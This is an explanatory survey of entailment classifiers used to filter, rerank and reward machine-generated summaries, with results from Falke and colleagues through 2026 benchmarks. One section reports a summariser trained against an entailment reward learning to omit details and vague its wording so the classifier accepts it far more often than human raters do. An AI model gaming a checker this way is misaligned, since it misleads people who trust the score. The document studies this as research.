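# Entailment classifiers as filters and rerankers for generated text, and their effect on human preference

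## What an entailment classifier does and how it can select text

An entailment classifier is a machine-learning model that takes two pieces of text and estimates whether the second follows from the first. Researchers developed this task mainly to test how well computers handle meaning, but later used it to check generated text. Language models, the systems that write summaries, chat replies and answers to questions, produce fluent sentences that often go beyond their sources or conflict with them. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) reported in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* that up to 30% of machine-written summaries contain such errors. If a classifier can detect these sentences, a developer can use it to remove them or to choose the best of several drafts. An experiment that measures whether the selected text is better supported may not show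 whether readers like it more, and vice versa.

### The task and its three labels

An entailment classifier performs natural language inference (NLI), the task of determining how one text, the hypothesis, relates to another, the premise, which is accepted as given. For example, the premise might be "The council voted on Tuesday to close the library on Harbour Street." Three candidate sentences each relate to this premise in a different way.

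- "The council has decided to shut a library." This follows from the premise, so the label is *entailment*.
- "The council voted to close the library in order to save money." The premise gives no reason for the vote, so the label is *neutral*.
- "On Tuesday the council voted to keep the Harbour Street library open." This conflicts with the premise, so the label is *contradiction*.

The neutral sentence may well be true. Kryściński and colleagues distinguish fact checking, which compares a statement with everything known, from checking a statement against one source that may itself be wrong. An entailment classifier does only the second, so "supported" means that the source backs the statement, whether or not the statement is true.

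Two collections of human-written pairs have supplied much of the training data. To build one of them, the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015, *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*) showed about 2,500 online workers photo captions without the photos. For each caption, a worker wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photo (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that was definitely false (contradiction). This gave 570,152 pairs, split equally among the three labels. Bowman and colleagues then collected four more labels for each of about a tenth of the pairs. All five labels matched for 58% of these pairs, and at least three matched for 98%. People agreed least about neutral pairs. Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.60 for neutral, 0.72 for entailment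 and 0.77 for contradiction.

Captions describe simple visible scenes and rarely involve time, belief or possibility. In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) therefore repeated the exercise with premises from ten genres, including telephone calls, government documents, travel guides and fiction. Their corpus, MultiNLI, contains 433,000 pairs.

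Workers were instructed to write these pairs using the premise and what they knew about the world, so a classifier can learn from them what a sensible reader would infer, which is a looser standard than logical proof. The contradiction label also assumes that both sentences describe the same scene. Bowman and colleagues give the example of two sentences about a sinking boat, one placing it in the Pacific and the other in the Atlantic. The sentences conflict if they describe the same sinking and are otherwise unrelated. A photo caption usually describes a single scene, but a long news article can easily cover two separate sinkings.

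An entailment classifier takes a premise and a hypothesis together and computes one number for each of the three labels. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts the model, over hundreds of thousands of pairs, so that the label people chose gets a higher probability. For the "save money" sentence, a trained classifier might return 0.10 for entailment, 0.86 for neutral and 0.04 for contradiction (these figures are invented). At best, each probability estimates how often people would choose that label for a similar pair. The estimates are worse for machine-written text, sometimes much worse, because it differs from the training pairs.

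### Filter, reranker, resampling

Selection requires candidates that differ, which they do because text generation usually involves chance. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by drawing from a probability distribution. Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, limits each draw to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen value *p*. A low *p* such as 0.4 keeps the text close to the most likely wording and makes it prone to repetition, while a *p* near 1 allows unlikely tokens, and the text tends to drift off topic.

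The simplest way to use the classifier is as a **filter**. The developer chooses a score, such as the probability of entailment, and a threshold. The program keeps each generated text whose score reaches the threshold and discards the rest. Developers usually set the threshold using labelled examples. For example, in *SummaC*, a study of entailment classifiers as detectors of errors in summaries, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) picked a separate threshold for each dataset on validation data kept apart from the test data. If no text passes, the filter returns nothing. This matters little when the aim is to clean a large set of training examples, but when a user is waiting for an answer, the developer has to choose between a refusal and the unfiltered text.

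Some filters split an answer into claims and delete those with low scores. Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, point out that when such methods delete every claim, they treat the empty answer as an abstention, which by convention contains no error. They also object that the trimmed answers are often incomplete or unhelpful, particularly when one claim depends on another.

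A **reranker** scores every candidate in a fixed list and returns the one with the highest score. Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, took their list from beam search, which develops several likely wordings in parallel. If the list consists of *n* separate random draws, the procedure is called best-of-*n*. If all five summaries of an article misreport it, a reranker still returns the highest-scoring one, unless the developer also sets a threshold. A reranker also depends more on exact scores than a filter does. A filter with a threshold of 0.85 accepts both 0.86 and 0.99, while a reranker always picks the 0.99, even where the difference is classifier error.

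**Resampling** puts the filter in a loop:

1. Draw a sentence, or a whole text, from the language model.
2. Score it against the premise.
3. If it passes, keep it and move on to the next one. If it fails, discard it and draw again.
4. Give up after a fixed number of failures.

The expected number of draws until one passes is one divided by the chance of passing. Uscidda, Trager and colleagues (2025) note this in *LATTS*, where they resample steps of mathematical solutions with a verifier that scores correctness instead of entailment. If one draw in five passes, the loop needs five draws on average. A limit of five attempts would still leave about a third of cases without a passing draw, since 0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33.

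Uscidda and colleagues compare four ways to handle that third: stop and return a default such as "I don't know", accept the highest-scoring reject, redo the previous step, or restart from the beginning. Accepting the highest-scoring reject amounts to best-of-*n* on the cases where the generator did worst. Mersinias and Mahowald (2023), in *For Generated Text, Is NLI-Neutral Text the Best Text?*, apply an entailment classifier to each new sentence of a continuation. They stop after seven failures in a row and restart if they have fewer than two sentences. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), a study of how readily models endorse what users have done, drops a prompt after five failed tries and reports how many prompts it lost. That number matters because dropping prompts leaves only the ones on which the generator can pass, so a comparison with unfiltered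 output is fair only if the same prompts are removed from both sides.

Terminology in this area is inconsistent. In the sycophancy study, "rejection sampling" means resampling until an output passes. In *WebGPT* (2021), which describes an OpenAI system that answers questions using a web browser, it means best-of-*n*. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reserves the term for a third procedure, in which developers select the best outputs and then train the model further on them, whereas best-of-*n* leaves the model unchanged.

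### Premise, unit and pass rule

Every such system also needs a premise, and the choice of premise affects which label is desirable. In summarisation, the premise is the source document. Falke and colleagues note in a footnote that information missing from the document would count as neutral in NLI terms but is still an error in a summary, so only entailment is acceptable. For a continuation of a story or article, Mersinias and Mahowald use the earlier text as the premise. They draw on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of cooperative speech, in which a good speaker neither contradicts nor repeats what came before. A sentence that the earlier text entails adds little, so they aim for neutral.

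For chat programs, *Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (Welleck, Weston and colleagues, 2018) checks replies against a persona, a short list of facts about the character that the program plays. Only contradiction does harm here, because a neutral reply such as "How are you today?" is perfectly acceptable. A rule that favoured entailment would favour a program that recites its persona.

Then there is the unit. A developer can give the classifier the whole source and the whole output at once, or break both into sentences. Laban and colleagues show how much this can matter with a four-sentence document and a three-sentence summary whose last sentence has no support. Given both texts whole, a competitive classifier returned a 0.91 probability of entailment. They then ran every document sentence against every summary sentence and combined the results with a formula that Falke and colleagues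 had used for reranking:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_{i} E_{ij}$$

Here $E_{ij}$ is the probability that document sentence $i$ entails summary sentence $j$, and $n$ is the number of summary sentences. The formula takes the highest entailment probability for each summary sentence and averages these values over the summary. The highest values were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which average 0.67. Without the third sentence, the score would have been 0.985.

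Averaging the scores is also debatable. With a threshold of 0.6, this summary would pass despite its unsupported sentence, whereas using the lowest sentence score would give it 0.04. Emmenegger and colleagues, whose scores come from a language model's ratings of its confidence in each claim, multiply the scores instead. This penalizes long answers, since ten claims at 0.95 each come to only 0.60. Kryściński and colleagues argue that single article sentences are often too small a premise, because a summary sentence may combine several parts of the article, or a pronoun may refer to someone named three sentences earlier. They compare each summary sentence with the entire document.

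The last decision is which rule a text must satisfy to pass. The "save money" sentence had invented probabilities of 0.10 for entailment, 0.86 for neutral and 0.04 for contradiction. It fails a rule that entailment must be likely, say above 0.5. It passes a rule that entailment must be likelier than contradiction, which Mersinias and Mahowald use in their "entailment" condition. It also passes their neutral rule, which requires a neutral probability above 0.85, and a rule that rejects only texts for which contradiction is the likeliest label, which is close to how Welleck and colleagues penalise replies. The description "we filtered with an NLI model" could refer to any of these four rules, and this unsupported sentence passes three of them.

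### A higher score, better support, and preference

Selection can change the classifier's score, people's judgment of whether the text is supported, and people's preference for it. The score rises almost automatically, because keeping the highest-scoring of ten texts gives a higher average score than keeping the first, even if the scores are random.

Judging support requires a human reader who has the source. Falke and colleagues asked workers whether each summary sentence was "correct given the information in the article", a question that leaves out style and usefulness. Human preference depends on all three. The library story fully supports "The council voted on Tuesday", but the sentence is nearly worthless as a summary. Selecting better-supported text may or may not increase preference, depending on how else the selection changes the text.

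Entailment classifiers are not trained on preference data, and even a score built to predict preference can diverge from it. WebGPT's developers chose among answers with a reward model, which learns from human choices which answers people like. Because selection exploits that model's errors, they used a second reward model, trained on separate data, to forecast the effect on preference. The forecast worked well up to 64 answers per question, but they expected it to become too optimistic for sufficiently large numbers of answers.

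Experimenters measure preference mainly with rating scales and paired comparisons. On a rating scale a person gives each text a number, often from 1 to 5. In a paired comparison the person sees two texts for the same prompt and picks one or declares a tie. *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a language model from the company Cohere, describes both in one session: annotators first rate each text from 1 to 5, then state a preference, with the order of the texts shuffled because position can sway the choice. Ratings can reveal that both texts are poor, which a comparison alone would hide. The usual summary of the comparisons is the win rate:

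$$\text{win rate} = \frac{\text{wins} + 0.5 \times \text{ties}}{\text{wins} + \text{ties} + \text{losses}}$$

Counting each tie as half a win, 45 wins, 20 ties and 35 losses give a win rate of 55%, where 50% means no preference. Leaving out the ties gives 56%. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026), a study of models that imitate judges' questions, also computes a strict win rate that counts only outright wins, which here would be 45% and would look like a loss.

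Ties matter most when two systems are close, as two drafts from the same language model often are. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a median tie rate of 11.4% across the pairs of systems it examines, and 21.1% among pairs with small differences. For a margin near the low end of its range, a 90% chance of detecting the difference requires 186 judgments if ties are dropped and 300 if they count as half a vote. An experiment with 100 comparisons that finds no preference for filtered text could easily have missed an effect of that size.

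## Reranking news summaries by entailment

Before 2019, several groups had built entailment into the training of document summarisers, but they did not test whether the summaries became more correct. Falke and colleagues were the first to isolate this effect. They kept the summariser fixed and used an entailment classifier to choose among its drafts, so any change in the error rate had to come from the choice. They measured only correctness, not which summaries readers preferred, and most later work did not measure preference either.

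### The 2019 test

For each CNN or *Daily Mail* article, a 2018 summariser by Chen and Bansal produced a list of candidate summaries through beam search. Crowdworkers read each summary sentence next to the full article and marked it correct, incorrect or unclear. A single incorrect sentence made the whole summary incorrect. Untrained workers miss subtle errors, so Falke and colleagues first worked out how many workers they needed. Agreement with two annotators from their own lab levelled off at nine workers, with a Cohen's kappa (another measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.74. The workers found errors in 26 of 100 summaries from Chen and Bansal's system, compared with 8 from an older system that copied more of the article's wording.

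They scored each candidate with the formula given earlier, which finds the highest entailment probability that any article sentence gives each summary sentence, then averages these values. The formula takes the maximum over article sentences because one supporting sentence is enough. Averaging over them would lower the score of a true summary sentence because most of the article is about other things. The formula does average over summary sentences, because each of them needs support.

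For the first experiment, Falke and colleagues sampled five candidate summaries for each of 200 articles and paid for labels on all 1,000. Reranking can change the outcome only for the 107 articles whose candidates included both correct and incorrect summaries. They tried five classifiers: decomposable attention (DA) and ESIM, both trained on SNLI; InferSent and shortcut-stacked encoders (SSE), both trained on MultiNLI; and BERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of text and then trained further on MultiNLI. In the table, an error removed means a correct summary replaced an incorrect one at the top of the list, and an error added means the reverse.

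| Order of the five candidates | Incorrect summary on top | Errors removed | Errors added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search (no reranking) | 42.1% | – | – |
| Random | 50.7% | 16 | 26 |
| DA | 51.4% | 13 | 23 |
| SSE | 45.8% | 18 | 22 |
| ESIM | 39.3% | 23 | 20 |
| InferSent | 38.3% | 24 | 20 |
| BERT | 28.0% | 25 | 10 |

Two of the five classifiers made the rankings worse, and DA did no better than a random pick. ESIM's net gain was three articles, which could easily be due to chance. Only BERT's result stands out. Its swaps helped on 25 articles and hurt on 10, and a split at least that uneven would occur about once in sixty tries if swaps were equally likely to help or hurt. Even so, BERT ranked an incorrect summary first for 30 of the 107 articles, though each of those 30 had a correct one in the list.

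In a second experiment, closer to real use, Falke and colleagues used ESIM to rerank all 100 beam candidates for each of 100 test-set articles, then collected labels for the new top-ranked summaries. The share of incorrect summaries rose from 26% to 29%, with 11 errors removed and 14 added. They did not test the fine-tuned BERT, the only classifier that had clearly helped, because it was not yet available to them.

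The three extra errors are weak evidence that reranking does harm. With only 100 summaries and 25 changed verdicts, the result is compatible with either a modest gain or a modest loss, though a gain of more than about seven percentage points would be hard to reconcile with it. A longer list is also likely to be harder to rerank, because 100 candidates give more chances for a false sentence to get a mistakenly high score. In addition, these lists were not guaranteed to contain a correct summary.

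### "Built for inspection"

To see where the classifiers went wrong, Falke and colleagues tested them on a simpler task that didn't require searching a long article or averaging over a summary. They assembled 373 triples, each with one article sentence and two summary sentences covering the same content, one correct and one incorrect. A classifier fails on a triple if it gives the incorrect sentence a probability of entailment at least as high as the correct one's. ESIM failed on 32.4% of the triples, BERT on 35.9%, and the other three classifiers on between 37.3% and 42.6%. Random guessing would fail on half, and crowdworkers failed on 16.1%.

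In one triple, the article sentence says that a home built for the former Australian prime minister Malcolm Fraser and his wife Tamie opened for inspection a day after his death. The correct summary sentence says that the home was built for the couple. The incorrect one reads "the home was built for inspection, just a day after his sudden passing." All of its words appear in the article sentence, and all five classifiers gave it an entailment probability of at least 96%.

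Only BERT scored the correct sentence higher than the absurd one, at 99% against 96%. ESIM gave the correct sentence 94%, DA 86%, SSE 54% and InferSent 34%. A filter would have done no better than a reranker here, because at a threshold of 90%, all five classifiers would have accepted the absurd sentence and three would have rejected the correct one. Falke and colleagues suspected that the classifiers relied on word overlap, a shortcut that other researchers had already documented, and that training on captions and mixed genres had prepared them poorly for news.

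### Later attempts on the same pairs

The 373 pairs became a small standard test. Later papers report the percentage of pairs ranked in the right order, so ESIM's 32.4% error rate becomes a score of 67.6%. BERT scores 64.1% and the crowdworkers score 83.9%.

Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, dropped entailment classifiers in favour of question answering. Their method, QAGS, has three steps:

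1. One model writes questions about the summary, of which QAGS keeps 20.
2. A second model answers each question twice, once from the article and once from the summary.
3. The score is the average word overlap between the paired answers.

In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a summary of a knife attack in London calls the attacker Faisal Khan instead of Usman Khan, the name in the article, and the question about his name exposes the error. QAGS ranked 72.1% of the pairs correctly, compared with 70.0% for a classifier that Kryściński and colleagues had trained on deliberately corrupted sentences. When Wang and colleagues checked 400 questions about BBC summaries by hand, they found that the question-answering model had answered 32.5% of them wrongly from the article. They also warn that a summary copied straight from the article would score almost perfectly, and that QAGS does not measure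 fluency or how much of the article a summary covers.

A second approach also used entailment, but on smaller units. Goyal and Durrett (2020), in *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment*, start from a grammatical parse, which links pairs of words in a sentence by labelled dependency arcs. Their classifier estimates whether the source supports the relation each arc expresses, and the sentence's score is the mean over its arcs. In the Fraser sentence, the source supports the arc from "built" to "home" but not the arc from "built" to "inspection", so the method can in principle locate the error. Goyal and Durrett define a sentence as wrong if even one arc is unsupported, which is a reason to use the minimum arc score instead of the mean, but they found the minimum very unstable.

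No large set of hand-labelled arcs existed, so Goyal and Durrett derived labels from paraphrases. They counted an arc as supported if it occurred in the original sentence or a good paraphrase of it, and as unsupported if it first appeared among the lowest-ranked outputs of a paraphrase generator. The derived labels matched their hand labels 82% of the time.

The arc classifier reached 83.6% on the 373 pairs, practically level with the crowdworkers. Ordinary sentence-level classifiers had improved too. Trained on MultiNLI, BERT scored 72.3%, and the later pretrained models RoBERTa and ELECTRA scored 78.3% and 82.0%. The gap between the arc classifier and ELECTRA is six pairs. The arcs help more in a fairer comparison that holds the amount of training data fixed. With 42,000 examples derived from MultiNLI, the arc version scored 78.5% and the sentence version 68.8%. But on 100 pairs of paraphrases,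 the full arc classifier and ELECTRA tied at 79.0%. Counting the share of a summary's arcs that also occur in the source, without any training on entailment, gave 74.8% on the news pairs, more than BERT.

Goyal and Durrett also tested the ELECTRA classifier at several checkpoints during its training on MultiNLI. Its accuracy on MultiNLI rose steadily, while its accuracy on the summary pairs fluctuated. Its best checkpoint on the summary pairs beat the arc classifier's best result, but it was not the checkpoint with the highest MultiNLI accuracy. Developers normally pick the checkpoint with the best NLI score, so they get a more or less arbitrary reranker.

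Falke and colleagues had noticed something similar across their five classifiers, though part of their evidence is weak because DA's 86.4% on SNLI and InferSent's 70.3% on MultiNLI come from different tests. SSE and InferSent can be compared more cleanly, since SSE was more accurate on MultiNLI but worse at reranking. BERT was far ahead of both on MultiNLI and was also the best reranker of whole summaries, so NLI accuracy is some guide to reranking performance, but it is too coarse to choose between classifiers with similar scores.

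Perhaps the training examples were too easy. In *Adversarial NLI for Factual Correctness in Text Summarisation Models*, Barrantes and Herudek (2020) added Adversarial NLI, a set of examples that people wrote to fool the best classifiers available, in three rounds of increasing difficulty. The extra training raised scores on the 373 pairs by four points, or 15 pairs, for both BERT (71.3% to 75.3%) and RoBERTa (78.6% to 82.6%). XLNet, another pretrained model, rose from 79.4% to 81.0%.

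Barrantes and Herudek's starting figure for BERT is seven points above the 64.1% that Falke and colleagues had reported for nominally the same set-up, and they could not explain the difference. Goyal and Durrett's BERT scored about the same as theirs. Falke's 2019 BERT was probably not as good as it could have been, which makes its absence from the test-set experiment more regrettable.

In about two thirds of the pairs that the improved RoBERTa still got wrong, the two sentences were nearly tied, with the correct one's probability at least 0.9 times the incorrect one's. In five pairs the classifier was badly wrong. In one of these, a man named as Saleh talks about a masked militant who appears in beheading videos, and the classifier strongly favoured a summary in which Saleh himself appears in the videos.

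Another of the five pairs casts doubt on the labels. The "correct" sentence has Nicolas Sarkozy's alliance winning "the departmental elections", and the "incorrect" one has it winning "departmental elections". It is hard to see how the source could support only one of them. If many pairs are like this, scores in the mid-80s may be close to the highest the test can measure.

Several different methods have since reached that range. *BARTScore* (2021) scores a summary by the probability that a text-generating model assigns to it given the source, without using entailment. After training on news summaries, this method reached 83.6%. The same paper reports 63.0% for ROUGE-2, a simple baseline that counts shared two-word sequences, which is about the same as the 2019 BERT. In *ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization*, Luo, Xie and Ananiadou (2023) asked the March 2023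 version of ChatGPT which of the two sentences was more consistent with the source, and it chose correctly for 85.2% of the pairs.

Comparing two sentences is easier than judging one, however. An article in Luo and colleagues' data states that people on welfare payments made up half of a rental company's income. ChatGPT accepted a summary that left out the words "half of" when it was shown only that summary. When it was also shown the correct version, it picked the correct one and named the missing words. A filter has to judge each summary alone, so a good score on the 373 pairs doesn't guarantee a good filter.

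### From pairs back to whole summaries

A classifier that orders sentence pairs well can still be a poor reranker of whole summaries. In *Looking Beyond Sentence-Level Natural Language Inference for Downstream Tasks*, Mishra, Patel and colleagues (2020) repeated both of the 2019 validation tests. A RoBERTa classifier trained on MultiNLI ordered 81.8% of the sentence pairs correctly. With whole articles as premises, it ranked a correct summary first for only 49.5% of the 107 articles, compared with 57.9% for beam search without reranking. Splitting the articles into sentences, as Falke and colleagues had done, raised the classifier's figure to 66.4%.

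Mishra and colleagues blame the length of the premise, which averages 22 words in MultiNLI and 738 words for the articles in this test. They therefore converted reading-comprehension questions into premise and hypothesis pairs, with passages of about 270 words in the largest set. The classifier trained on that set scored 86.6% on the sentence pairs and 75.7% on whole summaries, without any splitting.

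Premise length may not be the only problem. Utama, Bambrick and colleagues (2022), in *Falsesum*, found that training on two other collections with long premises hardly helped, but training on the kinds of mistakes summarisers make did. They had a model insert plausible errors into human-written news summaries, either by recombining facts from the article or by inventing new ones. Adding 100,000 such examples to MultiNLI raised the whole-summary score from 51.4% to 72.9%, again without splitting the article.

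| Scorer | Sentence pairs in the right order | Correct summary on top (107 articles) |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, no reranking | – | 57.9% |
| ESIM (Falke and colleagues) | 67.6% | 60.7% |
| BERT (Falke and colleagues) | 64.1% | 72.0% |
| QAGS (Wang and colleagues) | 72.1% | – |
| RoBERTa, adversarial examples (Barrantes and Herudek) | 82.6% | – |
| Dependency arcs (Goyal and Durrett) | 83.6% | – |
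| *BARTScore*, trained on news summaries | 83.6% | – |
| ChatGPT (Luo and colleagues) | 85.2% | – |
| RoBERTa, long passages (Mishra and colleagues) | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| RoBERTa, inserted errors (Utama and colleagues) | – | 72.9% |
| Crowdworkers | 83.9% | – |

On sentence pairs, the best score is 19 points higher than ESIM's, but on whole summaries, the best later result beats the 2019 BERT by only four articles out of 107. The scoring formula may partly explain the difference. With a whole article to search, it takes the largest of many noisy probabilities, so one mistakenly high value is enough to make a false sentence look supported. The pair test doesn't expose this weakness because it uses only one source sentence.

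### Training on the score

A developer can also use the classifier's score as a training signal, so that the summariser learns to write text that scores well in the first place. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, did this with an 11-billion-parameter summariser and a classifier of the same size. They also collected human ratings that go beyond correctness. For an article $x$ and a summary $y$, the total reward was:

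$$(1-\alpha)\,\log P(\text{entailment} \mid x, y) \;+\; \alpha\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

The first term grows with the classifier's probability that the article entails the summary. In the second, $\pi$ is the summariser in training and $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is the summariser before this training. This term penalises summaries that are much more likely under $\pi$ than under $\pi_{\text{start}}$, which keeps the model from losing its ability to summarise. A larger $\alpha$ keeps $\pi$ closer to $\pi_{\text{start}}$.

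The training data were BBC articles in which the opening sentence serves as the summary of the rest. That sentence often contains facts that appear nowhere else in the article, so a summariser trained on such data learns to add unsupported facts. Three raters per summary answered four yes-or-no questions about 100 summaries from each system. Raters judged the summary fully supported in 27.3% of answers with ordinary training and 56.6% with the entailment reward and $\alpha$ at 0.1. The share of positive answers also rose from 61.6% to 78.0% for salience (whether the summary picks out what matters) and from 35.0% to 61.0% for conciseness, while comprehensibility stayed at about 99%. Roit and colleagues give error margins of about five points either way, which are somewhat too narrow because they treat three ratings of one summary as independent, but the gains are large enough to exceed corrected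 margins.

Filtering the training data with the same classifier helped far less. Roit and colleagues trained another summariser on only the 60% of examples that the classifier accepted, and raters judged 31.3% of its summaries to be supported, barely more than without the filtering.

The summaries got shorter, from an average of 21.7 words and punctuation marks to 17.7. The share of these that also occur in the article rose from 69% to 75%, but copied stretches stayed very short, so the summariser did not simply copy sentences. It seems mostly to have learned to leave things out. Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries from a version with a larger $\alpha$ whose entailment verdict changed during training, nearly always for the better. In 27 of them the summariser had dropped a detail, such as the suspected offence in a report of two arrests. In 13 it had switched to vaguer wording, such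 as saying that astronauts "returned to Earth" instead of "landed in Florida". A much smaller model, with 220 million parameters, shortened its summaries even more, to half the usual length.

The classifier accepted 94.7% of the new summaries, but the raters accepted only 56.6%. Most of the remaining errors were names, numbers, places and job titles that the article does not mention. One summary called a man the Irish ambassador; he had been an ambassador, but the article never mentions it. Optimising against the classifier cannot remove errors like this, which it does not detect. Roit and colleagues suspect that the classifier accepts such details because it learned the same facts in its own training.

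Ratings of salience and conciseness reflect what readers want more closely than ratings of correctness do, but they don't measure preference. Each rater judged one summary at a time, and an invented detail may have lowered a summary's scores on more than one question.

Roit and colleagues compared their entailment-trained summariser with an earlier one trained on people's choices between summaries, using a set of Reddit posts. The preference-trained system wrote 37 words on average, against 27 for the entailment-trained one. The classifier accepted 94.6% of the preference-trained system's summaries, about the same as for a summariser with ordinary training, and 99.4% of the entailment-trained system's. So training on preference had produced longer summaries with no gain in entailment, though the underlying models also differed. Roit and colleagues could have tested preference directly by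 asking readers to choose between the two systems' summaries, but they used only automatic scores.

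## How reliable entailment checks are on generated text

The wide gap Roit and colleagues found between their classifier's labels and their raters' is probably close to a worst case, because they had trained the summariser to score well with that classifier. For text that nobody has tuned to pass a classifier, the main public test is LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of eleven datasets in which people marked whether a document supports a claim, usually a machine-written one. On this benchmark, *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* ranks general language models, prompted with the document and the claim, alongside models trained for entailment or a related task. The benchmark has only two labels, so neutral and contradicted claims both count as unsupported.

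The leaderboard reports balanced accuracy, the average of two rates:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{supported claims accepted}}{\text{all supported claims}} + \frac{\text{unsupported claims rejected}}{\text{all unsupported claims}}\right)$$

The leaderboard computes balanced accuracy for each of the eleven datasets and averages the results, so a checker that accepts every claim scores 50%. Under plain accuracy, the same checker would score 92% on RAGTruth, the largest dataset, where 15,102 of the 16,371 claims are supported. The claims in RAGTruth come from answers and summaries that language models wrote from supplied documents.

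### Scores in late 2026

Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, list the six best published averages as of 15 November 2026, which range from 77.8% to 79.5%. All six belong to decision models, which return a probability for each of a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. They work much like entailment classifiers, except that the developer chooses the question. The GauntletScore system, which Hobbs and Hinson sell, combines three models and also scored 79.5%. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 78.5% to 80.5% and contains the four best published averages, so the order at the top is little evidence of which system is better.

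Entailment checks have improved slowly. SummaC (2021) relied on ordinary entailment classifiers, and AlignScore (2023) trained one model on several related tasks. MiniCheck (2024), a small model trained on synthetic examples, matched GPT-4. A later MiniCheck with seven billion parameters led the leaderboard for a while, ahead of the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In October 2025, HalluGuard reported 77.6% for Qwen3-32B, an open language model, and the best score a year later was only two points higher.

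The cost of checking has changed more. The leaderboard's maintainers estimated that checking the whole benchmark could cost $100 with GPT-4, compared with about $1 with a small model. In late 2026, the decision model Jev costs about five cents per thousand claims.

The averages also combine very different scores on individual datasets. The leading systems score around 90% on REVEAL, which contains machine-written reasoning steps, and between 59% and 61% on ExpertQA, which contains answers to specialists' questions. Because such different systems all score barely above chance on ExpertQA, the human labels may be part of the problem. The labels have also been public for years, so any of these models may have seen them in training.

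### Two kinds of error

Two checkers can have the same balanced accuracy even if one accepts too many claims and the other rejects too many. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) tested Jev and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact. Averaged over datasets, their balanced accuracy was 73.3% and 73.8% respectively, a difference well within the noise. But Jev accepted 23.2% of the unsupported claims, compared with 14.1% for GPT-6 Astra.

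Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, found an even sharper contrast on 2,675 whole responses from RAGTruth. The decision model Decider and the general language model gpt-6-sol both scored 82.7%, but Decider missed 31.5% of the responses with unsupported content, while gpt-6-sol missed 5.9% and rejected 28.8% of the good ones.

The table compares these results using the same measures. Reader A is one of GauntletScore's decision models, tested alone. The figures for the 495 claims are higher than the averages above because they pool all the datasets.

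| Test | Checker | Supported text accepted | Unsupported text rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-AggreFact, 29,320 claims | Reader A | 89.1% | 66.6% | 77.9% |
| LLM-AggreFact, 29,320 claims | GauntletScore | 81.9% | 77.2% | 79.5% |
| LLM-AggreFact, 495 claims | Jev | 81.8% | 76.8% | 79.3% |
| LLM-AggreFact, 495 claims | GPT-6 Astra | 73.4% | 85.9% | 79.6% |
| RAGTruth, 2,675 responses | Decider | 96.8% | 68.5% | 82.7% |
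| RAGTruth, 2,675 responses | Jev | 85.6% | 79.4% | 82.5% |
| RAGTruth, 2,675 responses | gpt-6-sol | 71.2% | 94.1% | 82.7% |

The general language models are the strict ones here. GPT-6 Astra might have done better with more reasoning. Do Rosario and Atef told it to answer without reasoning in its output, and at its low effort setting it also used no hidden reasoning on most claims. A higher effort setting added only 0.3 points, but they did not try a prompt that invited it to reason.

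A developer can trade one kind of error for the other by moving the threshold, if the checker returns a usable probability. When Do Rosario and Atef kept only the 56% of claims on which Jev was most confident, the share of unsupported claims it accepted fell from 23.2% to 10.7%. On the most confident 35%, it fell to 2.1%. Hobbs and Hinson used agreement between two decision models instead of a threshold. Both models confidently accepted the same 20% of claims, and 98.7% of those were supported. So a filter can be very reliable about a minority of texts, if the developer can discard the rest or check them another way.

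Entailment probabilities need checking against labelled data before use. Of the claims that Jev gave about a 5% chance of being supported, 29% were supported. GPT-6 Astra's interface returned no token probabilities, so a developer who wants a score has to prompt the model to state one, and stated scores are much less reliable.

### Word overlap

All five of Falke and colleagues' classifiers accepted the sentence about a home "built for inspection", which reuses the article's words in a new and false arrangement. McCoy and colleagues built the HANS test set in 2019 to isolate this weakness. Each hypothesis in HANS consists of words from its premise, and half of the hypotheses do not follow from their premises. One example pairs the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" with the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor". A classifier that mostly matches words will label this pair as entailment,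 and the MultiNLI-trained classifiers of the time usually did.

The 2026 results seem to show a trace of the same tendency. Two of LLM-AggreFact's datasets consist of news summaries. Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini (2024), in *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks*, measured how much the summaries in the parent collection copy from their source articles. A typical word in the CNN and *Daily Mail* summaries is part of a copied stretch of about ten words, compared with about one word in the XSum summaries, which compress a BBC article into one sentence.

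Reader A accepted 97.4% of the supported CNN summaries but only 76.5% of the supported XSum ones. It rejected 36.8% of the unsupported CNN summaries and 75.1% of the unsupported XSum ones. Copied text passes more easily whether or not it is supported, as one would expect from a checker that relies on overlap.

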